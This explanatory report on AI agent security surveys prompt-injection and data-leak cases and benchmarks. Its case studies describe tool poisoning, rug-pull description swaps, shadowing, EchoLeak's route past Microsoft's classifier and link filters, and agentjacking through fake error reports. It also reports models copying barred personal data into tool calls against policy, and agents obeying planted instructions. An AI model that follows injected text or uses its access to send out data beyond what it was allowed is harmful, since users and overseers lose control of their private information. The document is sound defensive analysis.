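A tool call can leak data even when the call is valid, the task is legitimate, and the recipient is a service the agent is supposed to use. This happens when one of the arguments contains data that should not have been sent. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested how often models make such calls. They asked models to draft background for a product offer and gave them an invented customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The models could read the profile, but the experiment's policy barred all four values from the tool call.

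Dong and colleagues tested six levels of pressure on the model. At the lowest, the call only had empty slots for the values. The other five added a memo, standing in for text from an attacker, with increasingly insistent claims that the values were required. At the highest, a supposed compliance lead overrode any instruction to leave them out. The researchers combined each level with four versions of the privacy policy and ran each of five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic once on all 24 combinations, for 120 sessions.

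| Policy the model received | Sessions with at least one barred value in the call |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| A general rule to minimise data | 18 of 30 |
| An explicit ban on the four values | 14 of 30 |
| A ban that overrides memos and claims of authority | 8 of 30 |

Half of the sessions therefore contained a violation, and in those the model copied an average of 3.25 of the four values. The first row is weak evidence of disobedience, because no rule forbade the model from filling in a slot marked "age". When the model received a rule, it broke it in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models had no violations, and the three Claude models had eight in 18 sessions.

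Individual models' rates ran from 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's result looks better than it should because the software could not recover a tool call from 10 of its 24 responses, and those sessions count as clean. The experiment used one task and one trial per combination, which is too little data to rank the models. Dong and colleagues don't break the results down by level of pressure, so it is unclear how much the models would have disclosed without the memo.

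No data left the test machine, so none of this was exfiltration. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction: the model commits a violation by writing a barred value into an argument, and disclosure follows only if the host executes the call. In their account, whether a value may travel depends on five things:

allow(source, value, purpose, destination, field)

Tool permissions and format checks can't settle whether a tool call leaks data, just as they couldn't protect the payout account in Mellafe Zuvic's test. Reading the model's explanations doesn't help either. The DeepSeek models produced 26 of the 60 violations without mentioning that they were making an exception. The host has to inspect the call's arguments, and to judge them it needs a record of where each value came from and where it may go. Data labels can provide that record.

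### Removing each condition from Ana's assistant

Ana's assistant has all three properties of the trifecta. Meta discusses a similar example, an email assistant, and removes one property at a time.

Ana's company could remove untrusted content by restricting the assistant to documents she wrote and mail from colleagues. No outsider could then steer it directly, so it could work with the contract and send messages freely. But it couldn't open the supplier's page, which her task requires, or sort mail from new customers. Some untrusted text would also still reach it, because a trusted colleague may forward or quote a supplier's email. The assistant could also still send the contract to the wrong Maria by mistake.

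Ana's task needs only the web tool and the message tool, so the host could remove access to her private data by leaving out the other two for the session. Text on the page could then no longer expose the contract, because no tool could read it. However, she couldn't do tasks that combine the two kinds of source, such as comparing the supplier's new prices with last year's contract. The assistant could also still send a fraudulent message in her name. Under Ayzenberg's reading of the Rule of Two, her messaging account is a sensitive system, so the session would still have all three of Meta's properties, though only two of Willison's. Limiting the message tool to the one colleague she named would remove most of the risk of a fraudulent message.

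External communication is the hardest condition to remove, because the web tool can also send data out. The host could fetch the one address Ana gave, switch off web access, and only then open her mailbox. Meta allows for this kind of one-way switch within a session. The host would also have to save the summary as a draft for Ana to send, and stop the chat window from loading images or previews in the assistant's reply. With every channel closed, the contract could leave only if Ana sent it herself. She would still get her price comparison, but the assistant couldn't follow links after seeing her mail or send anything while she was in a meeting. The supplier could still put something false in the summary, and Ana might pass it on.

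### Two harmless servers in one host

Suppose one MCP server reads the files in a folder on Ana's computer but has no internet connection, and another opens public web pages but has no access to her files. An agent connected only to the first has private data but no way to send it out. An agent connected only to the second reads text from outsiders but has almost nothing worth stealing. If a host connects one agent to both, the agent gets private files from the first server, and untrusted content and a way to send data out from the second, even though neither server has a bug or has changed.

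In 2025, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools to measure how common these ingredients were. By running them, they confirmed that 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could reach private data and 96 could send data out. Only two servers could do all three, so checking servers one at a time would have found only those two, but there were about 1.9 million ways to pick one server from each group. Many of those combinations would be useless to an attacker, like the one with the music collection. The counts are probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't register for about 30% of the servers.

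A Model Context Protocol article on tool annotations draws the same conclusion, that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Whether a tool for searching email is safe, for example, depends on which other tools the agent has.

The situation is worse if one of the servers is malicious. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that cannot query a banking server directly but can instruct the assistant to do so. A server receives only what the model puts in a call and the host lets through, so the paper goes too far in concluding that installing any server gives it access to the data of all the others. But if the host checks nothing, the conclusion is nearly true. The maker of the banking server can't prevent this alone, because MCP doesn't show a server which other servers the host has connected.

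## Documented cases of leaked data and misused authority

A published test closely resembles the example of the weather server that steers a banking tool. In April 2025, researchers connected an agent to a WhatsApp account and to a malicious server of their own, and the agent sent them the account's message history. Researchers have since reported comparable failures involving GitHub's MCP server, Microsoft 365 Copilot, several coding agents and a browser assistant.

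### WhatsApp and tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), published by the security company Invariant Labs. The model receives the full description, but many hosts show the user only a simplified version. In one test, the researchers gave the code editor Cursor a tool that was presented as adding two numbers. Its description led the agent to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool as an argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval prompt didn't show the keys.

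In another test, the adding tool came from a malicious server and an email tool came from a trusted one. The agent sent every email to the researchers, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another. The notification also describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

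Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined the two. The researchers connected Cursor to a server that could read and send messages in a user's WhatsApp account, and to a server of their own with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the researchers' server started, it supplied a new description, and Cursor did not ask for approval again. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen.

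The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the server's text. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the messages, because the agent read them with the account owner's access. Cursor showed an approval prompt before the message went out, but the visible part contained an unfamiliar phone number and the start of an ordinary message, with the stolen text out of view.

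On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a test without a malicious server. Someone who knew the user's number sent a message, the agent read it while listing recent chats, and the user's contacts leaked. This was slightly harder to achieve than with a malicious server. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, perhaps because of their training. More than a year later, in June 2026, Harvey (2026) reported in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* that SafeBreach Labs had got Google's Gemini assistant to leak data after it read a WhatsApp notification.

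The host was in the best position to prevent the attack in the first WhatsApp test. Willison (2025) argues in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that hosts should show users each tool description at the start and alert them if it changes. Invariant Labs had recommended that hosts store a fingerprint of the approved description and check the current description against it before running the tool. The user could also have declined to install an unknown server. The maker of the WhatsApp server could do very little, because its tools worked correctly and it had no control over the other server's text.

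A check for changed descriptions would not have stopped the second test, in which no description changed. It also would not catch a description that was malicious from the start, unless the user read it carefully. Many hosts still lacked even this check a year later. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance issued in May 2026, warns that an approved server can often change what it does without new approval.

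### Private repositories on GitHub

Developers keep their code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue". A "pull request" is a proposed change to the code, and in a public repository anyone can read it.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Invariant Labs researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server. They opened an issue in the public repository, as any outsider could, and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the account holder's salary and plan to move to South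 America.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, recognised the lethal trifecta in this one server, which could read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and publish data. Unlike the first WhatsApp test, the attack needed no second server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack therefore needs a user who has done that, or who approves a pull request without reading it.

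The two main accounts of the case disagree about its cause. According to Invariant Labs, the server's code has no flaw, and GitHub can't solve the problem alone because the problem arises from how the agent combines its tools. The NSA attributes the problem to blanket access, since the user's permission covered every repository, not just the ones the task needed. The NSA also writes of "malicious or compromised tools", which doesn't match the demonstration, where GitHub's tools worked as intended and only the GitHub issue was malicious.

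Both explanations are partly right. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent could not have read the salary. The user could have chosen such a token, but then could not have used the same connection for private work. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid and recommends that the software around the agent limit it to one repository per session. That would also have stopped this leak, but it blocks every task that involves two repositories, including harmless ones.

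In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would start scanning tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. It blocks a call that contains one, although most users can override the block. The scan would not have protected the salary, and GitHub says the feature won't stop leaks of other kinds of data.

In December, GitHub (2025) added two more measures. It began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, which helps against instructions that a human reader can't see, but not against ones in plain view. It also added an optional "Lockdown mode", which shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the repository. This directly addresses the weakness in the demonstration, because the outsider who opened the issue had no such permission. But public issue lists exist largely so that strangers can report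 problems, and the agent can't help with those reports in Lockdown mode.

Lockdown mode turned out to have its own confused deputy flaw. The server decides whose content to show by looking up who may change a repository. When several people shared one server, it made these lookups with the credentials of the first person who had signed in, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a June entry in a public database of software flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* lists the possible effects. The server could misjudge which content to trust, give users access to stored data based on someone else's permissions, or lose the protection completely once the first user's token expired. Version 1.1.2 fixes the flaw.

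This case fits Siu and colleagues' narrow definition, in which the deputy has access that the person asking lacks. The mistake was in ordinary code, not in a language model's judgement. The code used the wrong person's authority, much as Hardy's compiler did.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for employees of companies that use Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and gives the relevant parts to the model. Researchers at Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, found that one email from outside the company could make Copilot leak this material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that anything in the model's context was at risk, including the earlier conversation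 and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on a link, but it still depended on something the employee did. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked about a related topic. The data then left through an image in Copilot's reply, which the employee's browser loaded automatically.

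Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks with a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from replies, and a list of sites from which the page could load images. The researchers got past all three and kept Copilot from naming the email as a source, so an employee would have had trouble tracing the leak. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".

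That explanation is only partly convincing. The classifier failed at a task that is hard with any language model, but the link filter and the list of sites were conventional web security. Ravia says the attack combined traditional weaknesses with new ones. Microsoft could therefore close the route the data took without first building a model that never follows planted instructions.

Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files on its behalf, which describes a confused deputy. The comparison suggests looking for emails from outside the company that direct the model to data inside it. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, proposes isolating parts of the prompt from one another,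 along with better filters and restrictions on the model's output.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May, and had repaired the flaw by the time Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Gruss considered five months a long time, and told Goldman that one reason was that the problem was new, so it took time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

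As far as Aim Labs knows, customers could not have prevented the leak by changing a setting or being careful. Microsoft ran the search, the assistant and the page that displayed the reply, so only Microsoft could fix them. Customers did not need to do anything after it had.

### Agentjacking

Coding agents have broader authority than Copilot did. They can read files and run commands on a developer's computer, usually with all the developer's privileges. On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described how outsiders could exploit this access through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet called the attack "agentjacking".

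Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a website's public key, which it considers safe to publish, so an outsider can file a fake report. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent reads the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and may run code that the outsider chose. That code could reach the developer's cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. The agent becomes a confused deputy when it runs the code, and the attack also becomes exfiltration if the code sends the credentials out.

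Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attacks had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, ran Tenet Security's test code. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but it goes further than the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations, which used the researchers' own set-ups.

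Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as "exposed" because they had a valid public key that someone could use to file a fake report. Some of them may not use a coding agent that reads those reports, in which case they aren't vulnerable to this attack. The 85% figure is hard to generalise because Muncaster's article doesn't give the number of attempts behind it or how they were divided between agents.

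Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. By Tenet's account, which Forkast summarises, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says the filter treats the symptom. Sentry has a reasonable case, however, because real and fake reports arrive the same way, and a service that accepted reports only from known senders would miss many real errors. Sentry could still label the reports as outside text, but the host would have to act on the label.

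Tenet argues that the weakness is in how agents handle tool output and that it should be caught in the agent while it runs. Tenet has an interest in this conclusion, since it specialises in securing agents and has released a tool to do so. Neither Muncaster nor The Next Web reports a response from the companies that make Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, although these companies could do more about the weakness than Sentry could.

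Forkast blames the problem on the design of MCP and says that other developer services, including Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira, show the same pattern. But in April 2025, Willison had argued that such weaknesses aren't inherent to MCP and appear whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. EchoLeak supports his view, because Copilot retrieved the email through Microsoft's own search system. MCP does make these combinations much easier to set up.

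### A browser assistant that accepted a false click

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The attacks ranged from taking over a browser assistant to poisoning an agent's memory, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents them as variations on one weakness. The browser assistant was Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that can work with the pages and accounts a user has open. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

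Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The extension checked that a click had occurred but not that the user had made it, so another extension could start a task in the user's name. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then reads data without any visible sign.

Constantin groups this case with the other attacks, but unlike in the WhatsApp, GitHub, Copilot and Sentry cases, nobody had to plant instructions in a document. The model carried out one of its normal tasks, and a model that resisted every injection would have done the same. The weakness was that a click didn't show on whose behalf it was made, just as a file name didn't show whose authority Hardy's compiler should use. Anthropic, which makes the host, could prevent this by checking where the click came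 from.

The flaw matters most when the other extension has few permissions of its own. Many extensions already have permission to read every page the user opens, so they could read Gmail without Claude's help. An attacker who read the mail would also still have to send it out of the browser to exfiltrate it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since changed its extension.

### Evidence of real abuse

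None of these cases is a confirmed theft by a criminal. The NSA's guidance lists the GitHub and WhatsApp cases among risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world", but a risk can be on that list without having been exploited. In the WhatsApp entry, the NSA says that researchers demonstrated the attack.

Real attackers appear to have become interested in injection attacks. In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers had found ten injection texts aimed at AI agents in the wild. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These findings are evidence of attempts and intent. To confirm a theft, an investigator would also have to show that an agent followed the planted text and that the data reached an outsider.

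Such thefts would often be difficult to detect, because the agent acts with valid credentials and its actions look like the user's own. Tenet says that common security products missed its attack for this reason. The NSA says that many MCP systems keep minimal logs or none. A company could therefore lose data this way without finding out, so the lack of confirmed thefts among these cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a lack of reports, because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records.

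The demonstrations can't show how common the problem is either, because researchers publish the attacks that worked. Invariant Labs, Aim Security and Tenet all offer products against the attacks they describe, which gives them a commercial reason to make the danger sound severe. The basic findings are still credible, since Microsoft fixed the flaw it learned of and GitHub built defences against the kind of attack Invariant Labs had shown.

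### The cases compared

| Case | Authority | What the outsider controlled | Result | Response | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, April 2025 | User's WhatsApp account | A tool description; in a second test, a message | Chat history or contacts sent to the researchers | Advice to hosts; no single product to fix | Host |
| GitHub, May 2025 | User's public and private repositories | A public issue | Private details published | Secret scanning, hidden-text removal, optional Lockdown mode | Host, or user with a narrower token |
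| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Employee's mail, files and chats | An email | Data sent out through an image | Microsoft fixed it | Microsoft, as host |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Developer's computer and credentials | An error report | Test code ran at over 100 companies | Sentry filtered one text | Host |
| Lockdown flaw, June 2026 | First user's GitHub credentials | No planted text needed | Checks used the wrong person's access | Fixed in version 1.1.2 | GitHub, as server maker |
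| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | User's Gmail, documents and calendar | Another browser extension | Claude could read private data | Unclear | Anthropic, as host |

In all six cases, the software used valid permissions for the wrong party, and nobody had to steal a password. Better resistance to planted instructions would have helped in the first four, but not with the Lockdown flaw or the false click, which needed fixes to ordinary code.

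The cases also differ in how easily someone could fix them. Microsoft controlled every relevant part of Copilot and still needed five months. In the GitHub and Sentry cases, one company ran the server and others made the hosts. GitHub could filter what its server returned, but it couldn't control what an agent did with private data it had already read. Sentry could block one known text, but the host controlled whether a command ran.

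## How reliably models and filters resist injected instructions

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions since 2025, and in some tests of recent models no attack succeeded. Whether a host's developer can reasonably leave the problem to the model, perhaps with a filter as a second line of defence, depends on what those tests measured and how much harm one successful attack among many attempts could do.

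### Training and filtering

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an approach that OpenAI researchers called an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The operator's standing instructions rank highest, then the user's request, then text that tools return. Developers give the model many conversations in which a lower-ranking passage conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and reward it for following the higher one. They also search for planted instructions that the model still follows, and train it on those. OpenAI has automated this search with a system called GPT-Red, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

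This training makes the model less likely to follow planted text, and only testing can show how much less likely.

A classifier is a program, usually a smaller model, that reads text and estimates whether it contains an injection. A host can run one on a web page before the agent reads it, or on the agent's tool calls and replies before they take effect. Microsoft had a classifier in Copilot, and the EchoLeak email got past it. A stricter classifier would catch more injections but also block more harmless text. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 harmless messages a month and ten with planted instructions. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages will raise 1,009 alarms, 1,000 of them false.

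### AgentDojo

Testers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They also measure how often the agent completes the user's task while under attack, because an agent that refused every task would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, did much to establish this pair of measures. It simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, such as managing email or booking a trip, and 629 test cases that each combine a task with an attacker's goal. The models of the time completed less than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than a quarter of cases, and adding a separate injection detector reduced the success rate to 8%.

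AgentDojo is now mainly of historical interest. Its original attacks have been public for more than two years, so developers have had plenty of time to train models against them. A good score is useful evidence that a model resists known attacks, but weak evidence that it resists new ones.

### The MCP Security Benchmark

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the data that legitimate tools return. With MCP, an attacker can also run a server and so control a tool's name, description and parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested such attacks by running real tools. They took 304 tools from a public MCP platform and wrote 65 user tasks for them, such as finding national parks in California with hiking trails. They then made 405 malicious variants. Some had nearly the same name as a genuine tool, and others returned a false error message or text made to look like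 the user's. Combining these with six harmful goals gave 2,000 test cases. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking for changes in the agent's workspace, such as an altered file.

The tests covered ten models: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen3 models and three Llama models. These date from July 2024 to August 2025, so none is current. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases on average, from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

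A single model can be much more vulnerable to one kind of injection than to another, which the averages don't show. When a tool result contained text posing as the user, GPT-5 followed it in only 0.3% of cases, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions in 49%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more vulnerable to descriptions, while the other seven models were more vulnerable to the text in results. Invariant Labs had suggested after its WhatsApp tests that models may trust descriptions more than results. These data support that for only three of the ten models, perhaps because their developers had trained them to distrust tool results in particular.

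The most successful attack, at 77% on average, used a tool that asked for an argument it didn't need. But in the example Zhang and colleagues give, that argument is the name of the language model, which is hardly secret. Obtaining it would add as much to the attack success rate as stealing a password, if each were the attacker's goal.

More capable models are evidently not always more vulnerable to injected instructions. GPT-5 completed 84% of user tasks, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks on it succeeded much less often (37% against 61%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. They seem partly right, since Llama 3.1 8B completed only 34% of the user's tasks under attack and probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks because it lacked the ability to do them.

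To combine the two measures, the researchers multiply them:

net resilient performance = task success under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 came first, with 53%. The formula is convenient for ranking models, but it counts the two kinds of failure equally, which a bank, for example, would not. An agent scores 50% whether it completes every task and obeys half of the attacks or completes half of its tasks and obeys no attacks.

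The benchmark also tested MCIP, a classifier trained to recognise risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but it reduced task success from 57% to 49%, so the combined score barely rose. For GPT-5 the score fell from 53% to 47%, because the classifier stopped few additional attacks on that model and blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a classifier removes an argument the tool requires, the call fails. They suggest checking whether each argument is appropriate and cleaning it before passing it on.

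### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues tested whether an agent that summarises a web page can be led to send out private data without the user noticing. The host fetched a preview of any page the user mentioned, including its title and description, and added it to the model's context. The user always made the same harmless request for a summary. The researchers judged success by recording the agent's network traffic, not by reading its answers.

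The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final reply missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the reply was an ordinary summary and the data had left through a web request. Filters that examined each outgoing request separately also missed a lot, so a host may need to check all the data sent out over a whole session.

The 89% rate doesn't show what a current assistant would do. Lan and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from September 2024. They put the private data directly into its context and gave it a minimal system prompt covering only the format of tool calls. But they used simple, explicit attacks, so they weren't trying to find the highest possible rate. Their comparison of defences should stay useful longer than the rate. Measures in the prompt helped little, while restricting which sites the agent could contact and checking where redirects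 led helped considerably more. Those restrictions don't depend on which model the host uses.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote once and ran against every model. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until something works. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences this way. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

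The paper covered defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). It shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of security, since developers naturally test a defence against the attacks it was designed to stop. It doesn't show that every defence is worthless.

Since then, developers have changed how they test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results against adaptive attackers separately from those on an outside benchmark, and breaks them down by setting. For coding tasks, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for the later Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the June 2026 card. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single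 attempts that succeeded, then 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, it already accounts for repeated attempts and is a much better result.

These newer tests are still limited by the testers' budget and ingenuity. A company's testers can try hard to break its model, but a criminal who expects to make money may keep trying for longer.

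### Figures for recent models

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's October 2026 card gives the model a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injections, which means about one attack in 35 succeeded. The model scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy. Cross considers the lower figure more important for agents, which seems right because an agent spends much of its time reading text from outsiders. 鲍 reports 95.80% for the free model, GPT-6 Luna, or about one successful attack in 24. The tests used GPT-Red, the system whose attacks OpenAI trains against, so the scores may be lower against a different kind of attacker.

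The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. With so few scenarios, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was below about 2.3% for scenarios like those tested. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

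The 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't comparable to the 2.87% implied by GPT-6 Sol's score. Anthropic's figure allows for 15 attempts and comes from an outside company's test, while OpenAI's comes from its own test. The attacks, tasks and tools also differ. Such differences can matter a lot. GPT-5 leaked nothing in 75 trials by Zhao and colleagues, but attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time in the MCP Security Benchmark.

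Evidence on Google's Gemini 4 is harder to compare. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. The benchmark uses long tasks modelled on office work, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if it is right, every other known benchmark would have given this model a perfect score despite its weakness.

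Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the first, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews Anthropic's card for the second. They don't necessarily resist injected instructions better than their predecessors. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark when Anthropic released it in June, but on coding and computer-use tests it came between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

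The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that builds its own host may also lack the safeguards in the model maker's own products, so it can't assume the maker's figures apply to its host.

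OpenAI found that more capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and sometimes misidentify an ordinary obstacle as a prompt injection. In real use, this mistake could lead an agent to disregard a genuine warning.

### One success in many attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

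1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a p = 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that resists 99% of attacks would therefore probably fail at least once against someone who sent 100 malicious emails.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and two system cards provide enough data to check the formula. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares the formula's predictions, based on a single attempt, with the results after more attempts for this model and for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface without safeguards.

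| Model | Attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred or more, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 2% of situations and never works in the other 98%. The average rate is 1%, as before, but a hundred attempts in one randomly chosen situation would include a success only about 2% of the time. For a given average rate, such variation can only lower the probability of at least one success.

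Other departures from independence favour the attacker. An attacker who can see which attempts fail can learn from them and improve later ones. An attacker can also look for the vulnerable 2% instead of choosing at random. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real risk. In the observed results, safeguards reduced the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 only to 57.1%.

An attacker can also target many people once each. Suppose an outsider sends the same email to 2,000 employees, and each employee's assistant has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions planted in it. On average, two assistants will follow them, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model, they will probably tend to fail on the same emails. Most such mass emails would then affect nobody, and a few would affect many people at once.

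### Whether a low rate is enough

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection accepts that defences are imperfect and recommends limiting the damage when they fail. The post compares agents to customer-support workers. Customers sometimes deceive these workers, so employers limit the refunds they can give and look for signs of abuse.

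On this view, developers should consider the total damage from attacks, and low success rates reduce it a great deal. If an attack on a support agent gains someone a $20 refund and works once in a thousand attempts, few people will bother. Combining several imperfect defences can also work better than using one. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, reports that with Opus 5's training, injection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode together, the success rate "drops to ~0". Monitoring also helps, because a host that notices an attacker's third attempt and blocks the sender can prevent a hundred more.

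The comparison with fraud is weaker for stolen data. A bank can refund stolen money, but a company can't undo the disclosure of a contract. Leaks are also harder to notice than missing money. The user in Lan and colleagues' experiment received a perfectly good summary, with no sign of a leak. A company that doesn't detect its leaks can't measure them and adjust its controls as a bank does with fraud losses, so it can't tell whether its low rate is low enough. Human workers also differ from one another in a way that copies of a model don't, so a story that deceives one support worker may not deceive the next.

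The opposing position is that a security guarantee should not depend on the model's judgement at all. Baig and colleagues' stochastic-deputy argument leads to this conclusion, and a blog post, *The Unreliable Agent* (2026), makes the same point: "A prompt is an influence. A permission system is a constraint." For example, removing the mailbox tool from Ana's assistant protects her mail regardless of how many times an attacker tries or how good the model is. Designs that track where data came from apply the same idea to tasks that require the mailbox.

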